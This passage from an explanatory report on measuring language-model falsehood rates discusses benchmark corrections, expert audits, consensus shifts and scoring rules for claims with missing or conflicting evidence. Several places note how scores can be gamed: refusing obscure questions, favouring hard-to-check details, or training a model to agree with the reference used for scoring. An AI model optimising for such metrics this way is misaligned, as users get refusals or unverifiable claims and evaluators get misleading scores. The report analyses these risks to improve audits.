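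*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole exam. Outside experts reviewed each question, several models each tried to solve it eight times, and a team at Alibaba made the final decision. The team approved 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. It could not settle the remaining 689, for reasons such as missing assumptions, disagreement among experts or a lack of the right specialist.

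Many of the 1,143 revisions fixed notation or the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. The next table gives accuracy on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. The "edited" columns cover only questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the question itself or its final answer.

| Model | All, original | All, revised | Edited, original | Edited, revised |
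|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The edits appear to have affected roughly a quarter of the text-only exam, based on how the gains on all questions compare with the gains on edited ones. The corrections raised every model's score by 8 to 12 points but left these six models in the same order. As with the rescored FActScore biographies, the percentages changed much more than the ranking.

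Some of the gain may be circular. The models' attempts helped identify questions where the answer key might be wrong, and models could also propose repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but they were more likely to notice an error in the key when the models' answers differed from it than when the models had made the same mistake. Correcting errors unevenly in this way would tend to raise the models' scores.

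One of the corrections is debatable. It concerns a question about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft words that the first accepts or rejects. The task was to say how often the first model would accept a draft if both models were identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because drafting and checking run different calculations on the chip and can produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, which follows from the formula for accepting a word. Either answer could be defended, because the question didn't specify whether it was about the algorithm or a real machine.

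### Experts judging one claim at a time

Nobody knows in advance what a long research report will claim, so an answer key cannot cover it, and an expert has to check its claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well experts do this.

The study recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each specialist proposed six research questions in an area where they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. AI research agents wrote a report on each question. The specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, then judged about 40 important or risky claims in each as supported, inconclusive or contradictory.

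About a quarter of the claims the specialists received were hidden tests with known answers. Huang and colleagues made most of these by adding an error to a real sentence from a report, such as a false citation, a reversed cause and effect, or an overly broad conclusion. The others were narrow claims that a cited source clearly supported. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full payment depended on passing them, but not which claims were tests.

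Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly. The main results rest on 143 of these claims, 120 of which had planted errors, so an expert who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. If either "inconclusive" or "contradictory" counted as catching a planted error, the specialists accepted between 28% and 47% of the false claims, depending on how many of the 23 supported claims they got right.

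The 60.8% does not measure experts' accuracy on ordinary reports, where false claims are rarer. In the final version of the benchmark, 27% of the other test claims, those without planted errors, were unsupported. An expert who accepts too many claims would be right more often on such a mix, but would also understate the share of false claims. For example, if experts accepted every true claim and missed 40% of the false ones, they would report that 16% of claims were false instead of 27%.

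### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues then had the specialists reconsider their verdicts using evidence from AI agents. Their procedure, Audit-then-Score, treats the reference answers as a draft that anyone with better evidence can change. Each version of the benchmark stores every claim with its report, the current verdict and the reasons for it. A new model goes through four steps:

1. The model, called the challenger, judges every claim in the current version.
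2. Where it disagrees with the stored verdict, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor, who can be an expert or another model, compares the two sets of reasons and accepts the challenge only if its evidence or reasoning is stronger.
4. Accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the challenger receives its score against that version.

The specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger challenger each round. Huang and colleagues built an agent for the purpose, DeepFact-Eval, which reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and asks follow-up questions about each one.

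| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on known-answer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The first audit brought the largest gain, and the specialists did more than copy the agent. The published breakdown implies that the first agent judged about 73% of the known-answer claims correctly, so the specialists and the agent together (80.4%) did better than either alone. Specialists switched to the correct verdict in 80% of the cases where only the agent was right, and kept their correct verdict in 83% of the cases where only they were right.

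The procedure doesn't help when both make the same mistake, which happened for 11% of the claims in that round. None of these mistakes was corrected, because only a disagreement triggers an audit. A later challenger can expose them only if it has better evidence or reasons differently.

Experts don't have to review every disagreement. In a simulation where they audited a random 75% of disagreements in each round, final accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 90.9% when they audited all of them. When they audited only 25%, it was 76.2%. Requiring a second auditor, an AI, to approve each change made little difference.

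### Limits of the DeepFact result

Huang and colleagues built the known-answer claims and checked each planted error by hand. The specialists later confirmed the quality of the claims, so the answers are probably reliable. But a planted error may be easier for an agent to detect than a natural one. For example, an altered statistic conflicts with its source, while a research agent's own mistake might reflect a real gap in the literature. The 90.9% therefore does not establish that nine in ten of the benchmark's other verdicts are correct.

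The specialists also read the agents' arguments before they made their final decisions. On claims with known answers, this mostly moved them toward the truth, and an incorrect agent misled them on 2.8% of claims in the first audit. For the remaining claims, there is no independent way to tell whether an argument was right or merely persuasive. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time the specialists spent on disputed claims, rather than from the agents' evidence.

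The benchmark can also favor the models used to create it. DeepFact-Eval supplied the arguments in two of the three audits and later scored 83.4% on the benchmark with GPT-4.1, compared with 69.1% for the best competing system. It may well be the better verifier, but some of its lead could come from verdicts that the specialists adopted because of its arguments. Huang and colleagues recognize that repeated updates can adapt a benchmark to the challengers' habits, and they plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

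They also tested DeepFact-Eval on older fact-checking datasets and reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the official labels. After this review, its estimated accuracy on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. But a review limited to disagreements can only raise a verifier's score, because it leaves out the cases where the verifier and the label agree and are both wrong.

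Expert review also takes a lot of time. Experts spent more than 400 hours on the benchmark's 944 claims, which came from 20 reports. That is about 25 minutes per claim, so checking 10,000 claims at the same rate would take over 4,000 hours.

### Agreement among physicians

Auditors seldom have known answers for testing their experts, so they often measure how well the experts agree. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of health advice, OpenAI had 262 physicians write grading criteria for 5,000 conversations. GPT-4.1 then graded each response against the criteria. To test this grader, OpenAI compared its grades with physicians' grades, and the physicians' grades with one another. In five of the seven areas tested, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' grades better than the average physician did.

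That is a good result for the grader, but it also means physicians often disagreed with each other. Some of these disagreements were not about facts, since the criteria also cover matters such as requesting missing information and referring emergencies to hospital quickly enough.

The rate at which experts disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate. If two physicians give different yes-or-no verdicts on 20% of factual claims, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. The true rate could be higher, because two physicians who learned the same outdated rule will give the same wrong verdict.

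### Fact-checkers as authors of the standard

Professional fact-checkers can write reference answers and also judge how well a model's response matches them. The British charity Full Fact began doing this with chatbots in 2026. In a trial it published that August (Full Fact, 2026), several models gave misinformation when asked about fake images and false claims circulating online, even after the charity had published articles about them.

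Full Fact then set up a regular test. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report on the results, covers 22 questions that staff put to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact wrote a benchmark answer to each one, and its staff assessed the responses by hand on five criteria:

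- **Factuality:** whether claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognizes when it may not be.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer stays materially the same from day to day and when the wording of the question changes.
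- **Civic responsibility:** whether information on democratically important questions is balanced and avoids spreading misinformation.

The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims behind the sensitive civic topics. But they sometimes presented old figures or policies as current and did not consistently attribute claims to sources. One model abandoned a coherent answer.

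Several models also gave a single answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between its four nations. A claim-by-claim audit could easily miss this kind of error. For example, a chatbot might say that patients pay for NHS prescriptions. A verifier that found a government page about England would mark the claim as supported, although prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A fact-checker who knows the subject would notice that the answer applies only to England.

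Daily repetition reveals problems that a single test would miss, such as a chatbot that gives the right answer one day and the wrong one the next. But while ten weeks of daily runs produce about 1,540 answers per chatbot, they cover only 22 questions. If a chatbot consistently failed two of them, its failure rate would be 9%. Even if the 22 were a random sample of what people ask, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 29%. Full Fact chose the questions for their public interest, so the results are weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong in general.

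Only the first criterion directly measures false claims. Timeliness overlaps with it, but an answer can be entirely true and still fail on sources or balance, so a combined score would not be a falsehood rate. Balance also depends on editorial judgment, and a reader who distrusts Full Fact's judgment may distrust the score. The charity guards against this mainly by publishing its questions and benchmark answers. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, it also promises to publish the results in full and to apply the same editorial standards it uses for public figures.

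### Finding the consensus of a field

An auditor can avoid relying on a few individuals by using the published consensus of a field, which usually takes one of three forms. In a systematic review, researchers gather all the studies on a question that meet stated criteria and weigh them together. For a professional guideline, a panel turns such evidence into recommendations, often grading the strength of the evidence. For some large subjects, a standing body assesses the whole literature. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports go through several rounds of review by outside experts and governments.

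These documents usually state how certain their conclusions are, and the verifier has to take this into account. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. If the panel calls an effect likely and a model presents it as certain, the model has overstated the consensus, and a verifier that ignored the report's hedge would miss the error.

An expert consensus also reflects the evidence up to a certain date, usually before its publication. The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change came out in August but considered only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January. Conclusions can also change between reports. In 2007 the panel said human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, and in 2013 it said this was "extremely likely". An auditor who uses the latest report may be relying on evidence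 that is several years old.

Expert panels also cover a limited range of claims. They address questions that matter to many people, so consensus documents don't cover most claims in a typical chatbot answer, such as the year someone founded a choir.

### A consensus that changed

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media, under the word "FACT", that COVID-19 is not airborne. It said the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which were too heavy to hang in the air. Many scientists who study airborne particles disagreed, and in July 2020, 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to recognize airborne spread. Days later, the WHO accepted that it could not rule out such spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. In 2021 it acknowledged that people can catch the virus by inhaling infectious particles in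 the air, and by the end of that year it was using the word "airborne".

Suppose that a model had stated in April 2020 that COVID-19 is airborne, and an auditor had used the WHO's current position as the reference standard. The verdict on the same sentence would have changed twice:

| Date of the check | WHO position | Verdict on "COVID-19 is airborne" |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Not airborne | Refuted |
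| August 2020 | Airborne spread possible in some indoor settings | Insufficient |
| January 2022 | Airborne | Supported |

The way the virus spreads had not changed in the meantime. If 5 of the 100 health claims in an audit had depended on this point, the model's measured falsehood rate would have been five points higher in April 2020 than in January 2022. The rate for a model that repeated the WHO's original statement would have risen over the same period.

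Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "airborne". Hospital infection specialists traditionally reserved the word for diseases such as measles that spread over long distances, while aerosol scientists used it for any infection that people catch by inhaling floating particles. But the disagreement also had practical consequences, because ventilation and good masks matter more if the virus hangs in the air.

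Attribution would have avoided the problem, as with the misprinted concert programme. If the model had written in April 2020 that the WHO did not consider COVID-19 airborne but that some scientists disagreed, its answer would have stayed true. An auditor can reward such answers by judging them as claims about what each party believed at the time.

### The case for deferring anyway

Auditors still have good reason to use the consensus as their standard, because they usually can't tell which parts of it will turn out to be wrong. Suppose a panel is right about 970 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims, and an auditor overrules it on 50 of them, chosen no better than at random. Only one or two of these changes will correct an error, while about 48 will introduce a new one, so the number of errors in the standard will rise from 30 to about 77. Overruling the panel improves the standard only if the auditor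 is right in more than half of those cases, which is hard for someone with less expertise than the panel.

Deferring to expert consensus also limits the auditor's power. An auditor who can depart from the consensus at will can do so to help a client or favor a political view. When the consensus is published, anyone can check whether the auditor followed it.

A model that contradicts medical consensus is much more often wrong than early, and users who follow its advice could be hurt. Still, scoring against consensus could train developers to make their models repeat official positions, and it can penalize a model for being right early. In the airborne case, good evidence for the dissenting view existed well before the WHO changed its position. An auditor can reduce this problem by recording the date of the consensus and keeping the model's answers, so that someone can score them again if the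 consensus changes.

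## Poorly documented topics: when the reference is silent

No expert panel has reviewed when small-town choirs began, and few websites record it. If a model gives a year, an auditor may find nothing that supports or contradicts it, but the year is still right or wrong. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) distinguishes, for fact-checking in general, whether a claim is true from whether the available evidence can settle it. On topics that few people have written about, the rule for scoring claims with no evidence either way can affect the measured falsehood rate more than the choice of model does.

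### How thin coverage changes the rate

Let *f* be the true falsehood rate, *k* the coverage and *e* the chance that the verifier marks a false claim as supported. If every unsupported claim counts as false, the measured rate is

f(1 − e) + (1 − f)(1 − k).

The first term covers the false claims that the audit catches, and the second covers the true claims for which it finds no support. Suppose 3% of a model's claims are false and *e* is 2%. The measured rate is then 7.8% on a topic with 95% coverage and 41.7% on a topic with 60% coverage, although the model is equally accurate on both. A worse model, with 10% false claims, would get 14.3% on the well-documented topic. An auditor who tested the better model on the obscure topic and the worse model on the well-documented one would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

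Testing both models on the same topic puts them back in the correct order, but the measured gap between them still shrinks when the reference covers less of the topic. Their seven-point difference is measured as 6.5 points at 95% coverage and 4.1 points at 60%.

An auditor can instead count only refuted claims as false. Let *r* be the chance that the verifier finds a false claim contradicted, and *d* the chance that it wrongly finds a true claim contradicted. The measured rate is then

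fr + (1 − f)d.

If *d* is 1%, the model with 3% false claims gets 3.4% when *r* is 80%, but only 1.6% when *r* is 20%. A low *r* is likely on obscure topics, because a source refutes a claim only if it contains something incompatible with it. A newspaper report that dates the choir to 1987 contradicts a claim that it began in 1991. But if a model invents a story that the music teacher once turned down a job in Vienna, probably nobody has written that she didn't. So when a topic is poorly documented, the two rules err in opposite directions.

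The remaining option is to drop insufficient claims. The table compares the three rules for the same model, whose true rate is 3% throughout:

| Missing-evidence rule | Well documented (k = 95%, r = 80%) | Poorly documented (k = 60%, r = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient claims count as false | 7.8% | 41.7% |
| Insufficient claims count as not false | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Insufficient claims drop out | 3.5% | 2.6% |

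Dropping the claims with insufficient evidence gives the best result on the obscure topic, but that depends on the numbers chosen. Dropping them is accurate if the verdicts are right and the evidence settles true and false claims equally often. It understates the rate of false claims when they are harder to settle than true ones, as here, and overstates it when they are easier to settle.

An experiment on models from 2024 lets us estimate all four quantities for a real verifier. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) collected 300 true statements from newspapers and 300 false ones from a news agency's fact-checks. GPT-4o, with access to Wikipedia, labelled each statement true, false or unclear. It accepted 84 of the true statements (*k* = 28%) and rejected 3 (*d* = 1%). It rejected 113 of the false ones (*r* = 38%) and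 accepted 4 (*e* = 1%). If an auditor used this verifier on a model with 3% false claims of the same kind, the measured rate would be 73%, 2% or 7%, in the order of the table.

News statements are a hard test for an encyclopedia, so those figures would not carry over to biographies. GPT-4o reached 98.7% accuracy when the researchers gave it the right article, so missing evidence partly explains its results. Its caution also played a part, since Llama 3.3, with the same access to Wikipedia, accepted 256 of the true statements, along with 69 of the false ones. To know a standard's coverage, an auditor therefore has to measure it with the verifier that the audit will use.

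### From familiar subjects to obscure ones

The LLMpedia project of Saeed and Razniewski shows how verdicts change as subjects become more obscure. They had gpt-5-mini write an encyclopedia article from memory about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles on the subjects it had linked to, and so on until it had written about a million articles. A verifier compared claims from a sample of these with each subject's Wikipedia article. They told the verifier to treat an article's silence on a claim as insufficient evidence, never as refutation. As a safeguard, a program changed "refuted" verdicts to "insufficient" when the verifier's explanation was that the source did not mention the matter, which affected 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

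| Links from the starting article | Subjects with usable Wikipedia evidence | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample of all articles | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

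The measured rate of false claims rises from 6% one link away to 44% six links away if claims with insufficient evidence count as false, but never exceeds 2% if they don't. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not make more false statements about obscure subjects, and that the evidence does not cover all of the model's knowledge.

The table does not establish that, because the refuted share would also stay flat if the model made more false statements while each one became harder to refute. If the verifier never refutes a true claim, a refuted share of 1% means that 1.25% of claims are false when *r* is 80%, but 5% when *r* is 20%. Dropping the insufficient claims hints at such a rise in false statements. Averaged over articles, the refuted share of settled claims was 1.3% two links from the start and 3.5% at six. In a later description of the project, Saeed and Razniewski are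 more careful and accept that an insufficient claim may be either real knowledge or a plausible hallucination. The same doubt applies to Min and colleagues' finding that FActScore falls for rarer people.

Obscurity also affects comparisons between models. Saeed and Razniewski had two other models build encyclopedias from the same starting article and compared the first 120,000 subjects of each. On subjects that all three models chose, 11.4% of gpt-5-mini's claims were unsupported, compared with 20.9% of Llama-3.3-70B's. On a separate sample from gpt-5-mini's own encyclopedia, where Wikipedia covered fewer subjects, its figure was 21.4%. That 10-point increase is slightly larger than the 9.5-point gap between the two models on the shared subjects. But among settled claims, gpt-5-mini's refuted share rose only from 1.5% to 2.2%, still well below Llama's 4.8% on the shared subjects.

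### What the verdicts can establish

An auditor who doesn't want to guess about insufficient claims can report a range. Let *R* be the refuted share, *U* the insufficient share and *x* the unknown fraction of insufficient claims that are false. If the settled verdicts are right, the true falsehood rate in the audited sample is

F = R + xU.

Since *x* lies between 0 and 1, *F* lies between *R* and *R* + *U*. For the random sample of gpt-5-mini's articles, this range runs from about 1% to about 32%. Checking more claims in the same way would not narrow the range, because its width is *U*, the insufficient share.

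Economists call this situation partial identification, meaning that the data narrow the answer to a range but don't determine it. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) traces bounds for data with mislabelled or corrupted entries to Horowitz and Manski (1995). It points out that such bounds need outside information about how often the labels are wrong.

Some of that information exists for LLMpedia. A human annotator who saw the same Wikipedia evidence confirmed 29 of 33 "supported" verdicts and 27 of 33 "refuted" ones. If 4 in 33 of all "supported" verdicts were wrong and all of those claims were false, the upper end of the range would rise from 32% to about 40%, but this is a rough estimate because so few verdicts were checked. Even a small error rate can matter when the range is narrow. For the hypothetical model with 3% false claims, the range on the well-documented topic is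 3.4% to 7.8%, which excludes the true rate because the verifier wrongly refutes 1% of the true claims.

Adding sources can narrow the range for the share of false claims. Saeed and Razniewski checked ten claims from LLMpedia's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four, refuted none and left six open. A curated set of other websites supported five of those six, which brought the total supported to nine and narrowed the range from 0–60% to 0–10%. The share of refuted claims stayed at zero, so reporting only that figure would hide the improvement in the evidence.

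The websites helped in this example because they were used in addition to Wikipedia. When used instead of Wikipedia, they did worse on subjects that Wikipedia covers well. Saeed and Razniewski had gpt-5-mini write about 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited subjects, and Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the claims, while the curated websites supported 76.3%. The web check searched only for the subject's name and used at most three pages per subject, so it could easily miss a page about a particular claim.

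### The same biographies against two sources

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, changed the source used to check claims while keeping the text and the verifier the same. They mainly wanted to test five training methods meant to make models more factual. They applied each method to a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had the original and the five trained versions write biographies. They used VeriScore to check the claims against web search results.

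VeriScore does not separate contradicted claims from inconclusive ones. The score here is precision, the share of a biography's claims that the evidence supports, averaged over all biographies.

Amatya and colleagues repeated the check for 489 people who had a Wikipedia article, using passages from that article. The original model's precision was 35.1% against web search and 14.0% against Wikipedia, which correspond to falsehood rates of 64.9% and 86.0%. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web results supported, while the web results supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia did.

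The training method affected precision much less than the choice of source did. Four of the trained models wrote full biographies, and their precision against web search ranged from 28.1% to 34.4%. They differed from the original model by at most 7 points, whereas changing the source made a difference of 21 points.

The ranking of the models also changed with the source. Against web search, the models trained with FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the original model. Against Wikipedia, both scored above it, and for FactGRPO the difference was statistically significant. A developer who used only Wikipedia would therefore conclude that FactGRPO had improved the model. The model trained with a third method, KnowRL, scored significantly below the original under both sources. The fifth model, trained with FAITH, had the highest precision under both, but only because its answers were a few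 words long and contained 0.6 claims on average.

Wikipedia's coverage does not explain all 21 points. The copy dated from 2023, and the verifier, like FActScore's, had access only to the subject's own article. The program that chose passages from the article, in windows of 25 words, matched words rather than meanings, so it could miss evidence that was worded differently.

Off-topic claims probably contributed too. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. A web search easily supports such general statements, but an article about one designer is unlikely to contain them. When Amatya and colleagues gave no credit for irrelevant claims, the original model's precision against web search fell from 35.1% to 28.3%. Such padding is most likely when a model has little information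 about the person, so an audit of obscure subjects should check whether claims answer the question.

Two of the researchers also audited the verdicts by independently labelling 300 claims from all six models, without seeing the verifier's labels. A third of the claims came from answers to general questions. The two researchers agreed on 78% of the claims. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims that the verifier had accepted on web evidence, but only 65% of those it had rejected. In about a third of these rejections, the search results contained support that the verifier missed. Someone who saw only the final score could not tell these misses from gaps in the evidence.

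If the audit's proportions held for the original model's biographies, its precision against web search would rise from 35% to about 57%. The researchers confirmed 76% of the verifier's Wikipedia-based acceptances and 78% of its rejections, which would raise precision against Wikipedia from 14% to about 30%. Both corrections are rough because the audit deliberately balanced accepted and rejected claims and covered only a few dozen of each per model. They suggest that verifier mistakes explain much of the low scores but not the gap between web search and Wikipedia.

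The researchers judged whether the evidence supported each claim but did not check whether the claim was true, so the experiment can't show which of the two measured rates is closer to the true rate. Amatya and colleagues themselves warn against using such scores alone to certify that a system is factually reliable.

### Subjects that never enter the sample

An auditor can avoid most "insufficient" verdicts by testing only subjects that the reference covers. The measured rate then looks more precise, but it no longer describes the obscure subjects that users also ask about.

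LLMpedia's figures for the random sample already involve such a selection, because they exclude the 433 subjects for which the check found no Wikipedia article. If Wikipedia were the only source, every claim about those subjects would be rated insufficient. Including them would lower the supported share from 68.4% to 38.8%. If insufficient claims count as false, the measured rate of false claims would rise from about 32% to 61%.

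Saeed and Razniewski checked the subjects without a Wikipedia article against the curated websites, which supported 57.6% of the claims and refuted 0.6%. That result excludes another 122 subjects for which the search found no usable page. If an auditor uses Wikipedia where it has an article, uses the websites where it doesn't, and counts every claim about those 122 subjects as having insufficient evidence, the share of claims that could be false ranges from about 1% to 43% across all 1,000 subjects. The upper bound was 32% for the 567 subjects with a Wikipedia article.

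Benchmark designers often exclude subjects that their reference doesn't cover. For the closed-book FACTS test, Cheng and colleagues discarded any question for which annotators could not find a supporting Wikipedia page. Annotators also had to label a proposed answer inaccurate if they found no support for it online, even if nothing contradicted it. These rules make sense for a test of whether models remember what they have probably read, and they remove the problem of missing evidence from the scoring. But a good score doesn't show that a model is accurate about people or places without a Wikipedia page.

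Users often ask chatbots about poorly documented topics. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) extracted the names of people, places, products and other things from a million chatbot conversations. Of the 7,917 names kept, 52% had no Wikipedia page among the search results used as evidence. The models tested, all now obsolete, scored lower on these names. The researchers took this as a sign of more hallucination, but their scoring counted every unsupported claim as an error, so having less evidence to check against could have produced at least part of the difference. They had also removed every name for which the search left no usable web page.

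Even when a test includes obscure subjects, poor performance on them may have little effect on the overall score. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, 78% of the samples come from Wikipedia content about North America. Models did worst on African and Asian content, but it makes up too little of the test to change the overall score much. Even if all of the remaining 22% concerned Africa and Asia, a 20-point shortfall there would lower the overall score by only 4.4 points.

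Coelho and colleagues collected statements divided evenly among six regions. With Wikipedia as its source, GPT-4o labelled 52% of the North American statements correctly and 19% of the African ones. When the models received the right article, they scored between 97% and 100% for every region. The gap therefore seems to come mostly from what the models knew and what they could find in Wikipedia, rather than from difficulty in judging African statements. An auditor who used such a verifier and counted "unclear" as false would report that models make far more false statements about Africa, even if they made no more there than elsewhere.

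### Whom each rule disadvantages

All three rules are in use. FActScore counts insufficient claims, those the reference neither supports nor refutes, as false. In its GPT-5 tests on ordinary conversations, OpenAI counted claims in which its grader found an error, which is closer to counting only refuted claims. Saeed and Razniewski leave insufficient claims out of their precision figures.

Counting claims as false when the reference neither supports nor contradicts them suits uses where nobody should act on an unsupported statement, such as advice about drug doses. It also gives developers no reward when their models invent details that nobody can check. But it penalises models for answering questions about poorly documented subjects, even accurately, so a developer could improve the score by making the model refuse such questions. That would hurt people who want to know about a village clinic,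 a regional politician or a poet who writes in a smaller language, and who already have few other places to look.

Counting only refuted claims protects that kind of knowledge, but it can miss false claims that harm the people they describe. If a model writes that a little-known shopkeeper went to prison for fraud, probably no newspaper has reported that he didn't. If the model accused a celebrity of the same thing, a source would probably contradict it. The rule is weakest for people who don't exist, since an invented biography can have a falsehood rate of 0%. Saeed and Razniewski warn that LLMpedia may contain articles on subjects that the model made up. A developer could also lower the rate by training a model to prefer details that are hard to check.

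Dropping claims with insufficient evidence gives well-documented topics more weight in the score. In the hypothetical example, the evidence settles 96% of claims on the familiar topic and 60% on the obscure one. If a model makes equally many claims on both, about 62% of the scored claims come from the familiar topic. The score also doesn't show how many claims were dropped. A model with one refuted claim and 49 supported ones has a 2% error rate, whether it made 50 claims or 500.

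A range treats the model and its subjects more evenly, because it requires no assumption about the insufficient claims. But it may not support a decision. A regulator who wants to know whether fewer than 5% of a model's claims are false learns very little from a range of 1% to 32%.

One way to narrow the range is to count a source's silence against a claim only where the source should have mentioned it if it were true. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), which tests how well models handle such cases, requires the evidence to be complete for the exact scope of the question. An official list of everyone who sat in a parliament in 1990 can refute the claim that a person sat there that year, but it can't settle whether she was a member in 1995 or served on her town council. This rule would change some verdicts from insufficient to refuted and raise the lower end of the range. It helps least with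 obscure subjects, for which complete lists are rare, and someone has to confirm that each list is complete.

The auditor can also research a random sample of the insufficient claims more thoroughly, consulting local archives and people who know the subject. Suppose researchers checked 200 of gpt-5-mini's insufficient claims and found 150 true and 10 false, with 40 still unresolved. Between 5% and 25% of the sample would then be false. Applied to the whole audit, this would narrow the range from 1–32% to about 3–9%, before allowing for sampling error. At the 25 minutes per claim that experts needed in the DeepFact study, the work would take about 83 hours. If the auditor samples well-covered and obscure subjects separately, the report can give a range for each and show how much of the uncertainty comes from the obscure ones.

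## Contested topics: when references disagree

On well-documented topics, an auditor can have the opposite problem: plenty of evidence that points both ways. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 of a model's claims against two respected references, A and B. Both reject 19 claims and both support 921. On the other 60 they give opposite verdicts, and the model sides with A on 48 of them and with B on 12. The measured falsehood rate then depends on the conflict rule:

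| Conflict rule | Claims counted as false | Measured rate | Result with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decides | 19 + 12 = 31 of 1,000 | 3.1% | Pass |
| B decides | 19 + 48 = 67 of 1,000 | 6.7% | Fail |
| Either reference can reject a claim | 19 + 60 = 79 of 1,000 | 7.9% | Fail |
| Both references must reject a claim | 19 of 1,000 | 1.9% | Pass |
| Disputed claims drop out | 19 of 940 | 2.0% | Pass |

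Checking more claims would not resolve the disagreement. The margin of error is already only about one point under A and one and a half points under B, so the two results fall on opposite sides of the limit.

Some existing methods apply one of these rules implicitly. VeriScore's rule for conflicting search results in effect lets either reference reject a claim. A method that pools its sources and accepts a claim if any passage supports it rejects a claim only if both references do. The first method would reject 7.9% of these 1,000 claims, and the second 1.9%.

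Contested claims can also change which model looks better. Suppose a second model makes the same 19 errors but agrees with B on 48 of the disputed claims and with A on 12. Its error rate is 6.7% under A and 3.1% under B, the reverse of the first model's results. Rankings stayed stable when researchers rescored the FActScore biographies, but an auditor can't assume they will when the models agree with different references on the disputed claims.

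A developer who knew that A would be the reference could train a model to agree with A on all 60 claims. The model's rate under A would then fall from 3.1% to 1.9%, even if A was wrong about all of them.

### Why references disagree

References usually disagree for one of four reasons, and a more exact claim removes some of these disagreements but not others.

References may disagree because they describe different dates or places. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected web pages that Google returned for questions likely to produce conflicting answers. Pages on how many countries recognise same-sex marriage gave 35, 37 or 38, depending on when they were written. Adding a date to the claim settles this. Similarly, a claim that public transport is faster than driving needs to name a city, because the answer varies between cities.

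References may disagree because they use different definitions. A newspaper might date a choir from its first concert in 1987, and a concert programme might date it from its registration as a charity in 1991. Both would be right, and a claim that specified the event would get the same verdict from either source.

References may disagree because the evidence is mixed. Among the pages that Cattan and colleagues found on fasting and diabetes, one reported that small studies had found weight loss and a reduced need for insulin, while another advised people with diabetes against fasting. More exact wording separates what the small studies found, which a model can describe accurately, from whether fasting is good for these patients overall, which remains open.

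Finally, rival authorities may disagree about who has the right to decide. If two governments claim the same island, specifying a date or definition won't make them agree on who owns it. But both might accept that one governs it and the other claims it.

Cattan and colleagues had trained annotators sort 458 questions by the kind of conflict in their search results. Two people labelled each question separately and discussed any differences, and a third reviewed the outcome. They found no conflict for 161 questions. The remaining 297 divide as follows, with a judgment in the last column about whether better wording would help:

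| Conflict in the search results | Questions | Would a more exact claim settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible answers about different cases or meanings | 115 | Usually |
| Some pages are out of date | 62 | Yes, if it gives a date |
| Opinions or research findings conflict | 115 | Only in part |
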